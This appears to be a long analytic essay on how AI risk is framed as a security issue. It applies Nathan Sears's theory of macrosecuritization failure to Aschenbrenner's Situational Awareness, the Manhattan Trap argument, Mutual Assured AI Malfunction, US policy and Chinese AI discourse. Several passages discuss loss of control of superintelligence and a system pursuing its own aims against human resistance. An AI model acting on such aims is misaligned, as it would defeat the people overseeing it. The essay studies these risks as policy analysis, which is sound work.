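The political scientist Nathan Sears had already developed a theory about such moves. He died in March 2023, two months before the statement, having just finished a dissertation on why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humankind. *Against Aschenbrenner*, which applies the theory to a single essay, quotes his definition of "macrosecuritization failure". This occurs when someone with "a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy on an issue" presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states fail to respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralise the danger.

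Sears judges a warning by whether states did enough in response, which is a harder test than the one Buzan and Wæver of the Copenhagen School use, whether the audience accepted the argument. By Sears's test, a warning that every government endorses and none acts on is a failure. But a researcher has to know how large the danger is before judging whether the response was "sufficient", and securitization theory was supposed to avoid that question.

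Sears attributed the failures to competition between two accounts of the same danger, humanity securitization and national securitization. Speakers for humanity favour collaboration, mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty, while speakers for the state favour military strength, deterrence and a balance of power. Governments struggle to follow both because restraint that makes humanity safer can look like weakness to anyone worried about a rival.

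No world authority can speak or act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a Cambridge researcher, describes an earlier paper in which Sears defined a great power as a state able to destroy humanity. Only the United States, Russia and China qualified. The audience for humanity securitization is therefore three governments, which makes it much easier to find than Buzan and Wæver feared. Those governments are also the most powerful speakers on the subject, so the speakers and the audience partly overlap.

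Sears proposed three variables that decide which account wins:

- The stability of the distribution of power among states. When the balance is shifting, a government has more reason to fear that a rival will use a period of restraint to get ahead.
- The power and interests of domestic actors, such as scientists, generals or companies, who try to persuade the state.
- The beliefs of political leaders about what threatens them.

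When these conditions favour national securitization, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the danger to everyone. The variables at least let a researcher examine the conditions before the outcome occurs. Without them, the theory would come close to restating the failure, since great powers that disagree about a danger will not act on it together.

Futerman lists ten issues that Sears considered, including biodiversity loss, and counts four as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. Failure is therefore common but not inevitable. By including so many failures, Sears also avoided the field's common habit of studying only the moves that worked.

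### The bomb, the germ and the machine

The earliest of the three cases that the dissertation examines closely is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946. Presenting the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, Bernard Baruch told delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Lewis Jones (2025) quotes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. Baruch was appealing plainly on behalf of humanity, and he represented the only country that had the bomb, but the appeal failed. President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. The physicists Leo Szilard and Robert Oppenheimer had far less influence when they tried to restrain the bomb than when they helped to create it.

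Sears's next case, the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972), usually counts as a success because the great powers agreed to ban a whole class of weapons. Belfield doubts that it was one, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty, cheated, and launched the largest biological weapons programme in history. The audience accepted the argument, which meets the Copenhagen School's test, but the response looks inadequate by Sears's own test, since one of the three governments that mattered was building the weapons in secret. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty, so signatures alone would be weak evidence that anyone had accepted it.

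The AI case begins in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. According to Futerman, Sears found that governments had mostly securitized AI as a technology for national supremacy. The extinction statement came too late for the dissertation to cover, but the dissertation's three variables give a fair idea of the obstacles the signers faced.

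The distribution of power in AI is unstable, or at least looks that way to the competitors. Abiri reported only a narrow gap between American and Chinese models, so neither government can be confident about who will lead next year. Each has reason to fear that the other would catch up during a pause. The United States had a clear monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1945, which should have made restraint easier, but restraint still failed.

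The domestic actors are harder to assess. Scientists who warn about extinction have more money and better access than the atomic scientists had, and Futerman names several people connected with the AI safety community who held influential positions in 2024, including Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND. But Matheny had also worked on the chip controls against China, which are a clear product of national securitization. People who worry about humanity may gain influence in a government and then find that its available tools were built for dealing with rivals. Unlike Szilard, the scientists also share their cause with company leaders who profit from building the technology.

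Sears's account of the threatening "Other" fits AI unusually well. The Other is China when the nation is to be protected, and the AI itself when humanity is. A superintelligent system that pursued its own aims against human resistance would also fit Wæver's view of security politics as a contest of wills much better than pollution does. Campaigners against AI can therefore dramatize the threat as a struggle with an opponent, which campaigners against carbon dioxide cannot do. Their case is harder to make, though, because that opponent doesn't exist yet and many people doubt that it ever will.

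### Why a dangerous technology can become permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, gives reasons to doubt that a warning that fails at first will succeed later, when the danger is plainer. It builds on Sears's work and examines how countries came to adopt nuclear weapons and then to keep them.

Timing partly explains why nuclear weapons have been hard to eliminate. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered all of humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built armies and alliances around the weapon, and people had built careers around it. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

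Nuclear weapons also seem to offer a trade-off, since many people believe that they make major wars rarer but far more destructive if deterrence fails. If the chance of failure is one per cent a year, it comes to about four per cent over a four-year presidential term, which a president may be willing to risk, and about 63 per cent over a century. Each government enjoys the benefit now and leaves most of the expected harm to other countries and later generations, and its successor then faces the same choice.

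Surveys suggest that the public thinks similarly. Many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, but most don't list it among their country's biggest problems. They see it as distant, or as something they can do nothing about. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) also compares nuclear war to rare disasters such as asteroid strikes, and uses research on risk perception to explain why each generation may fail to act.

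Other scholars put more weight on the system of states. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied the atomic negotiations of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992, and concluded that policymakers working within a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global dangers. This makes emergency action harder to justify, since nobody can sustain an emergency forever. Lewis Jones argues that deterrence has become a "dangerous routine" that gives states a stable sense of who they are. The proposed remedy is "common security", in which the great powers restore their relations and seek safety together.

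The lock-in article suggests only that the nuclear pattern may "possibly" hold for AI, and that caution is wise. The argument about timing applies best to AI, because companies, armies and customers are coming to depend on the technology while experts still disagree about whether it could cause extinction. AI may even become permanent faster than the bomb did, since a nuclear arsenal matters to a few officials, while millions of businesses and ordinary users would notice if their AI models disappeared.

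The argument about deterrence applies poorly to AI, because people value AI for what it does every day, whereas governments value nuclear weapons for a war they hope never to fight. A government might build powerful AI to deter a rival, but most of the pressure to continue comes from profit and usefulness. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, where the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

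The danger also builds up differently. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which grow the longer a dangerous situation lasts, from transition risks, which end once people have got through a dangerous change. Nuclear deterrence is a state risk. Many people treat superintelligent AI as a transition risk, because a system that reliably shared human aims would pose no further danger. If they are right, the calculation about presidents and centuries does not apply, and a single well-managed period might be enough. Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung argue that making AI safe may be a long and untidy effort, more like curing all disease than curing polio. A solution might also fail later. On that view, AI resembles the bomb, and each government could again decide that the next small step was worth the risk. This is the more cautious assumption, though nobody has yet had a superintelligent system to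 test it on.

### Loyalty to humanity

Buzan and Wæver offered a simpler explanation for the weakness of appeals to humanity. Middle-sized groups, such as states and civilisations, last better as referent objects because each faces a clearly defined group of outsiders, which strengthens its members' sense of who they are. Humanity has no comparable outsiders, so people have few occasions to feel human in the way that a French citizen can feel French in contrast to Germans.

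AI could in principle supply the missing outsider, but only if people saw the system as separate from the country that built it. Most Americans would see a Chinese military AI as a Chinese weapon, and Beijing would see an American one the same way. The threat therefore tends to return to the middle level, as one country's threat to another. The scientists' dialogues worked against this tendency by having Chinese and Western participants sign the same statement, though agreement among experts does not amount to shared loyalty among populations.

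### Who would act for humanity?

Hobson and Corry worry about what would follow if the scientists persuaded governments to treat humanity as the thing to protect. They criticise "existential security", the policy framework in which Sears proposed to put the survival of humankind ahead of national security. They object that the category of humanity is not given in advance. Powerful groups have often decided who counted as fully human, and have used violence in the name of civilisation against those who did not. Talking about one humanity can also hide the fact that some people create extreme risks while others are more exposed to them.

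Hobson and Corry also worry about using a risk to justify emergency powers. A threat is something a government can try to block, but a risk is a condition that might someday lead to harm, and the search for such conditions has no natural end. Treating risks with the urgency of threats could therefore lead to security measures that are permanent and apply everywhere. Their example is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers worldwide surveillance and preventive policing as protection against technologies that could destroy civilisation. Whoever ran such a system would have enormous power, and Hobson and Corry expect this to be "a global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states.

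Sears had some of the same doubts. Belfield recounts a 2020 conversation in which Sears asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his work glossed over differences between people. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, questions whether survival should be the goal of nuclear politics, since under deterrence states base their survival on a threat of total annihilation.

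These objections are stronger against some measures than others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a government can require developers to report on training and test results without securitizing anything, since it already makes similar demands of drug companies and aircraft makers. A system in which a government or international agency registered, monitored and controlled every AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. Hobson and Corry's warning applies to that kind of measure. It also applies to the 2023 statement, because demanding protection without specifying a measure leaves powerful people free to choose one.

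But leaving AI alone does not spread power evenly either. A few companies and governments now decide how much risk everybody else runs, and most of the people exposed have never had a say. Hobson and Corry are right that "humanity" can disguise the interests of the strong, but the absence of rules that claim to protect humanity can disguise them too. A better test for a global measure is whether countries without AI labs could refuse or change it.

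### National measures as a step towards global ones

Sears described the two kinds of securitization as rivals, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think this is only partly true. They argue that a state protecting itself may protect others without intending to. A government worried that terrorists could use AI to build biological weapons might tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, or force developers to limit their models' abilities in biology. Either measure would also make people in other countries somewhat safer.

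A national security measure aimed at a rival can also protect against wider threats. Suppose Washington required AI labs to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that China could not copy them. The rule would serve US competition with China, but it would also make it harder for criminals to obtain the models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore describe national securitization as a possible "stepping stone" to macrosecuritization. Starting with a state is easier than starting with a treaty because a state already has ministries, budgets and police. They cite the example of biological weapons, where states gave up their own programmes for national reasons before negotiating the convention.

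The example is weaker than it looks. The Soviet programme shows that restraint by one state does not always lead another to follow, and the United States could safely give up biological weapons because it kept its nuclear arsenal. A government that gave up a lead in AI would lose far more if AI turned out to be as useful in war and commerce as its supporters expect.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also describe the opposite outcome, in which states treat AI as a source of military advantage and race for it. In the extreme case, a country that believed its rival was about to build a decisive system might bomb the rival's data centres. In their view, how a government defines the danger matters most. If officials fear misuse or loss of control, their national measures will tend to help other countries, because every country has the same problem. If they fear coming second, the measures will mostly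 speed up the race. This is persuasive, and it means that national measures can be a stepping stone to a treaty only when they address a shared danger, as a rule against AI-designed viruses would.

### The scientists' move by late 2026

By late 2026 their concern had reached the head of the United Nations. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Guterres named a measure and a deadline, which made his call much closer to the Beijing scientists' request than to the bare warning of 2023. His office gave him standing with every government, but he could not require the most important ones to act.

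Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk. Google stayed out, although the head of Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement. The United States and China also stayed out, which was a more serious problem for the scientists.

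Agreement on language would not have settled much in any case. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, describes "rhetorical convergence and operational fragmentation". The three use similar language about AI's dangers, but their institutions put it into practice differently. The kind of framework Guterres wants would therefore have to specify what inspectors may see and what a government must stop doing, or each signatory could interpret the same words differently.

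The beliefs of leaders, Sears's remaining variable, have been changing quickly in Washington. In September 2026 President Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By early November, after announcing a federal task force on superintelligence, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they do not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.

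## Situational Awareness and proposals for a government AI project

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He shared the fear of the signers of the extinction statement that people could lose control of superintelligent AI, and the race advocates' fear of China, but the fear of China shaped most of his proposals. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would take charge of building superintelligence, in an effort he called "The Project".

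### What Aschenbrenner argued

Aschenbrenner's military argument assumes that AI systems will be able to do the work of AI researchers. A lab could then run millions of them, and each generation could help build a better one, a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. Billions of automated scientists might then produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than ten years. In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, he compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of twenty or thirty years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against nuclear powers, because better sensors could find their submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable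 their missiles.

Aschenbrenner thought China could still compete despite export controls. In a decade it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has, so he thought it could probably build the largest data centres faster, and it could steal whatever its own researchers lacked. In *Lock down the labs*, he describes two targets for theft: the model weights, which would give a thief the finished system, and the labs' unpublished methods, which he thought could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten times larger. He considered Google DeepMind probably the most secure lab, but it rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, on which stopping North Korea would take level 3.

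An unnamed security expert estimated that China could probably steal the weights of an AGI even after a private crash programme to protect them, and that only something like a government project would cut the chance of theft below ten per cent. Aschenbrenner says this security argument is nearly enough by itself to require government control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a similar RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep determined states out without government help. But according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a national project that bought from existing suppliers could still end up with Chinese sabotage tools in its data centres, and moving those supply chains to the United States would take years.

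Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead matters for safety. A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check whether it could trust its systems, while a two-month lead would force it to keep going. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". The superpowers could agree to cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating and building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, the fear of cheating would push both sides to race. He would therefore offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. Under that deal, China would accept safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

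In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily", Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He doesn't expect literal nationalisation, and suggests the labs might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

### The essay as a securitizing move

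Aschenbrenner held no office, so his authority came from having worked at a leading lab. In *V. Parting Thoughts* he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understood what was coming, and that he knew, directly or through one other person, everyone who could plausibly run The Project. He also had an investment firm, which gave him a financial interest in what other people expected of AI.

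The referent object shifts over the course of the essay. Aschenbrenner calls AGI "an existential challenge for the national security of the United States", but elsewhere he wants to protect "the free world", or the survival of freedom and democracy. He presents the Chinese Communist Party as the main threat and uncontrolled AI as a second, which he takes seriously but calls manageable.

Aschenbrenner wrote for two audiences. He told AI researchers directly that they would have a duty to serve. Only Washington could authorise The Project, but he expected officials to reach his conclusion by themselves once AI had frightened them enough. The essay is an unusual securitizing move because he says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". In Wæver's theory, the audience can reject a securitizing move, but a reader who accepts that The Project is inevitable can only help it go well. However,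 Aschenbrenner also argues for The Project, calling it the only sane option and saying that an earlier start would be better.

Some of the measures would break with normal politics, such as monitoring researchers constantly, limiting their freedom to leave, and merging competing companies for the sake of national survival. Despite this wartime urgency, Aschenbrenner wanted to keep peacetime oversight by involving Congress. He suggested that the Senate confirm key officials, noting that even the vice-president had not known about the original Manhattan Project. His critics doubt that the oversight would last.

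### Futerman's critique

Gideon Futerman applied Sears's theory of failed warnings to Aschenbrenner's essay within weeks of its publication. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Aschenbrenner uses "existential" seven times, three of them to describe an "existential race" with China, and Futerman found only one use that unambiguously meant a danger from AI to humanity.

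These counts show what the essay emphasizes, but they make it look more single-minded than it is. In two of the three passages about an existential race, Aschenbrenner fears the race because it would leave no time to make superintelligence safe. He treats China as the reason the AI might get out of control. A better criticism is that he considers China as a possible partner in controlling superintelligence only after China has been defeated.

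Futerman also argues that the essay may help bring about the future it describes, because AGI might prove so expensive that only a state acting for its own survival would pay for it. In that case, The Project would happen only if people like Aschenbrenner persuaded officials that it had to, and states could pause by not spending money they had never planned to spend. Private investment has weakened this argument. Companies have kept paying for larger models without a Project, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of AI improving AI were arguably already visible. Aschenbrenner could still help create the race between governments, even if companies would have built the technology anyway.

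Futerman's best argument is that the first step of Aschenbrenner's plan would make the second harder. Aschenbrenner wants to build a lead by treating AI as a matter of national survival, and then use part of that lead to work on safety. But officials who have learned to see AI as a contest for survival will not easily agree to slow down, even when they are ahead, so somebody would first have to desecuritize AI, at least in part. American scientists kept building the atomic bomb after the German programme had failed, and in the 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

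Aschenbrenner imagines officials who have ambiguous safety test results and are considering a three-month delay when intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doesn't say what they should do. Officials in a security project would nearly always have a report like this, and they could rarely be sure it was false.

A defender of a government AI project could reply that the project can slow down without returning AI to ordinary politics. Generals delay operations when their equipment is unreliable, and a project director who saw uncontrolled AI as an enemy could delay a training run for the same reason. This reply is fair if the government treats the AI itself as a threat from the start. An institution founded to beat China would have to adopt that view later, against the interests of people whose jobs depended on the rivalry with China.

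### The replies to Futerman

Several readers replied to Futerman online, and some preferred Aschenbrenner's position. One reader objected to Futerman's claim that national securitization is "definitionally" dangerous. Futerman reasoned that anything leading to macrosecuritization failure must by definition harm our ability to deal with the threat, because Sears counts an inadequate response as part of such failure. The reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition.

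Futerman conceded that he had put the point badly and called Sears's definition "quite slippery". He said the real question is whether national securitization causes the failure. He also made a large concession, that states might respond effectively to a danger without accepting it as a threat to humanity. In Sears's cases, national securitization and the failure occur together, but a third cause, such as distrust between great powers, could produce both.

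Other readers doubted that governments would cooperate at all. One had moved towards Aschenbrenner's position because political opposition seemed likely to block every sensible measure, and because Republicans might at least listen to national security officials. This reader asked what option was left if neither a pause nor humanity securitization was likely. Futerman was also pessimistic about a second Trump administration, but he thought that ordinary regulation was still possible and that Aschenbrenner's plan was among the worst alternatives. He argued that the failure of one strategy is not a reason to adopt another with a poor record.

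Another reader could not see why Futerman thought humanity securitization was feasible for AI, and Futerman admitted that he had not fully argued the point. His essay gives some reasons for hope, such as the partial successes among Sears's cases and company leaders' public acknowledgement of a risk of extinction, which would be awkward for them to deny later. A ban on the most advanced AI would also affect far fewer people than a ban on fossil fuels. And no country yet has superintelligence, whereas negotiators in 1946 had to ask one country to give up a bomb it already had.

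These reasons make cooperation conceivable but not likely. The value of a lead also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. One reply pointed out that Aschenbrenner thinks researchers with a decent lead could solve the problem in months. Someone who expects it to take decades will see little use in a two-year lead, however the government obtained it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Futerman returned to the subject in December 2024, this time granting Aschenbrenner's premises. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that make a race look necessary also make it extremely dangerous. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, its abilities would have to improve too fast for any rival to catch up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. They also assume that governments understand this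 and care above all about their own survival.

War is the earliest danger. On these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before anyone finished the system, perhaps with a limited strike that it hoped to contain. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
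- The United States might hide the project, although China could watch its electricity use, its construction sites, its suppliers and its researchers.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. That would mean a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

Better security makes the problem worse in one respect, because China has more reason to attack if it can't keep pace by stealing the results.

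A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Losing control of a system able to overwhelm the world's armies would be a catastrophe. It would also be more likely, because AI that improved fast enough to outpace every rival would give its makers little time to develop new methods of control.

A country that kept control of a superintelligence might still lose its democracy, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This objection concerns the essay's own referent object, the freedom that Aschenbrenner wants to protect from a Chinese dictator. He replies that elected governments already control armies that could seize power, and that a private company would be a worse guardian. Laws and customs restrain armies, but so does soldiers' ability to refuse illegal orders. Katzke and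 Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need principles that let it refuse them too, and they doubt that a secret, hurried project would develop such principles.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their text requires this reading, although their table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the country that held back.)

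Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. With these numbers, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Inspectors could therefore miss a lot and still make restraint sensible.

But the result depends on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other country did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner in effect assumes the higher payoff, because he expects a winner with a comfortable lead to make its system safe and then dictate peace. Katzke and Futerman assume the lower one, because they think the winner would first have to get past war, loss of control and the collapse of its own institutions.

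They do not claim that cooperation is always rational. Suppose the US government estimates a ten per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a twenty per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers both outcomes equally ruinous. A government that cares only about national survival will build the system, even at the risk of human extinction. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below ten per cent would reverse the decision.

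Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement could work because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and would look different from civilian AI. This seems optimistic, because companies build their largest data centres for commercial products, and a lab would probably approach superintelligence by improving those products. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread their training across many sites or needed much less computing power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also starts from self-interest and uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

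### Deterrence by sabotage

Unlike Katzke and Futerman, who rely on trust, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy in March 2025 that relies on fear. All three had already taken part in efforts to securitize AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Schmidt had chaired the national security commission, and Wang had placed the advertisement about winning "the AI War".

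"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, agrees with Katzke and Futerman that a country would try to stop its rival from building a decisive weapon. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that neither side would try for sole control because each would expect this response. They therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, which rivals would notice and try to stop. They also want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to make more chips at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off the supply.

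The strategy has features of both sides of Sears's division. Each state protects itself with some of the most extraordinary measures possible, but the intended result is the mutual restraint that Sears associated with securitization on behalf of humanity. Futerman's position is closer to the strategy than it first appears, since he had suggested that an implicit threat of force could help uphold a moratorium.

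Deterrence works only if the threat is believable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war to stop what looks like harmless research, especially while many officials still think of superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Governments also can't count AI abilities as they count missiles, so a government might strike too late, or strike a project that was nowhere near success. Rendall and colleagues accept that a government might take the risk if it could plainly see an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But it might then have only weeks to decide, which is a poor basis for stability. The strategy seems more useful as a warning of what rivals might do than as a plan.

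James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, questions a premise that all these proposals share, arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. If he is right, the country that comes second keeps its deterrent, and both the race and the sabotage lose much of their justification.

### What Washington did

Some people with ties to Washington quickly took up *Situational Awareness*. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024. In November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It asked Congress to give the executive branch multiyear authority to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defence procurement system, which requires suppliers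 to fill those orders first.

The timing and vocabulary suggest Aschenbrenner's influence but don't prove it, because the comparison with the Manhattan Project was already common and the commission had been worrying about China long before the essay. The commission had no power to create the programme. It was another speaker asking Congress for an extraordinary measure, and a year later Congress had not acted on the request. At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea of a race to superintelligence had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. Most American politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a government project to build one decisive system.

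On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order told the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, train AI models on that data, and use them to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The department had 270 days to show the system working on at least one scientific problem.

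| | Aschenbrenner's Project | The commission's proposal (2024) | Genesis Mission (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence before China | AGI before China | Faster scientific discovery |
| Who does the work | Merged labs under government direction | Companies with long-term government contracts | National laboratories, with companies as partners |
| Money | Trillions of dollars from Congress | Multiyear funding from Congress | Available federal budgets |
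| Control of researchers | Secure site and constant monitoring | Left open | Ordinary federal security rules |
| Form | A forecast | A recommendation | An executive order |

The commission's proposal comes closer to The Project, because it has the same goal and would have used the defence procurement system to pursue it. But it left the labs separate and did not include moving their researchers to a secret site. The Genesis Mission shares little with The Project apart from the comparison to the atomic bomb. Trump used AI to serve science, through a department that already ran the laboratories and supercomputers. The order contains plenty of language about an AI race, but a president can reorganise federal research without persuading anyone that the nation's survival is at stake.

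It is too early to tell whether Aschenbrenner was right, since his deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not arrived. His prediction is also vague. He says that the security state will get involved "in one form or another", and he allows for defence contracts or a joint venture as well as a merger. On the loosest reading, a large enough Pentagon contract would confirm it. A fairer test would require government control over who can access the model weights and a single authority able to order a delay for safety, because his argument depends on both. The Genesis order gave the Department of Energy neither power over the private labs.

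## The Chinese government's security language about AI

China's leaders use the language of security partly to persuade their own officials, companies and citizens to adopt AI. Americans who want to race China often assume its government can simply order companies to build what it needs, but the leaders' efforts at persuasion suggest they are less confident of this.

### Security as a way to mobilise people

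Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues from official Chinese discourse that the central government is securitizing AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. On this account, the leaders present AI as a matter of survival to get other people to act, not to get permission to act themselves. Local governments have land and budgets, companies have engineers, scholars have expertise, and the public provides customers and data.

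Zeng thinks that China's historical anxiety about technology makes this language more persuasive. Mao Zedong promised at the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 that China would rise from a century of shame under foreign powers. Chinese schoolchildren still learn a saying, inspired by Stalin, which openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* translates as "Backwardness brings on beatings by others." So an official who warns that China is behind in AI doesn't have to explain why that would be dangerous. Securitization theorists call this kind of anxiety a facilitating condition, and the American chip controls of 2022 must have strengthened it.

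Zeng also points to regime security, meaning the survival of Communist Party rule. Zeng's earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* (2020), describes AI as one of several digital technologies the government uses to improve public services and strengthen its authoritarian control. If China fell behind in AI, the party would lose a tool of government as well as a source of national power. The referent object is both the nation and the party, which Chinese leaders present as inseparable.

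The early results looked more like an investment boom than a state of emergency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the period from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, with state planning, heavy investment and minimal regulation. China accounted for 48 per cent of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, but the government published its national AI plan only that July, so the plan can't explain most of the boom. Local governments also had ordinary reasons to want a new industry. Zeng's account of Beijing's aims is plausible, but it is harder to show that the security language, rather than the prospect of growth, motivated anyone.

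Zeng warned that security language helps to convince people at home but may also turn AI policy inward and make it more nationalistic, which would hurt China's AI industry and its hopes of leading the world. Calling AI a matter of national strength also gives foreign governments a reason to stop selling China chips or buying its software.

### Who has to agree in a one-party state?

China is a hard case for securitization theory because the theory's idea of an audience comes from democracies. A European prime minister may need parliament's consent to suspend normal rules, but the leaders of a one-party state seldom need comparable consent, so it is unclear why they would make a securitizing move.

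Vuori (2008) answered this in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation* by separating the purposes that security language can serve. In *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, Vuori lists five: to put an issue on the agenda, to justify future measures, to justify past ones, to deter an opponent, and to control subordinates. The audience is whoever can give the speaker what that purpose requires, such as a foreign government the speaker wants to deter or lower officials the speaker wants to obey. The mobilisation that Zeng describes is closest to controlling subordinates, although companies and scholars are subordinates only in a loose sense.

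Vuori's description of the Chinese state also suggests why leaders would try to persuade officials they could command. Perhaps twenty or thirty people lead the country, but their instructions pass through overlapping party and state offices, and local officials have their own interests and reasons to send false reports upwards. For example, a mayor who receives a hundred instructions could open an "AI industrial park", fill it with ordinary software firms and report success. By linking AI to national security, the leadership tells the mayor that this instruction matters more than most.

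Acceptance is difficult to observe in such a system. Vuori argues that Chinese citizens do not have to believe the official ideology as long as they comply with it, so an official or executive who repeats a slogan about AI and national strength may only be complying. Spending is better evidence, especially when a local government risks its own money. Public enthusiasm is also ambiguous. openDemocracy describes a broad embrace of AI among ordinary Chinese people, mixed with a fear of becoming obsolete if they don't master it quickly, but that fear may be about their jobs rather than the nation.

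Extraordinary measures are also harder to identify where the law does little to restrain the executive. Vuori responds that a communist state can politicize every issue without securitizing them all. Its leaders treat a few principles as untouchable, above all the leadership of the party, and reserve their harshest methods for threats to those principles. In 1999, for example, China's leaders began a national campaign against the Falungong spiritual movement. They could draw on a 1997 law that had replaced "counter-revolutionary" crimes with crimes of "jeopardizing national security" and kept the death penalty for them.

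A Chinese measure therefore counts as extraordinary only if it departs from normal practice in China, rather than in a liberal democracy. If the US government made every company register its chatbot and submit it to political tests, Americans would see a sharp break with normal rules, but a Chinese website owner who already works under censorship would find the same demand familiar.

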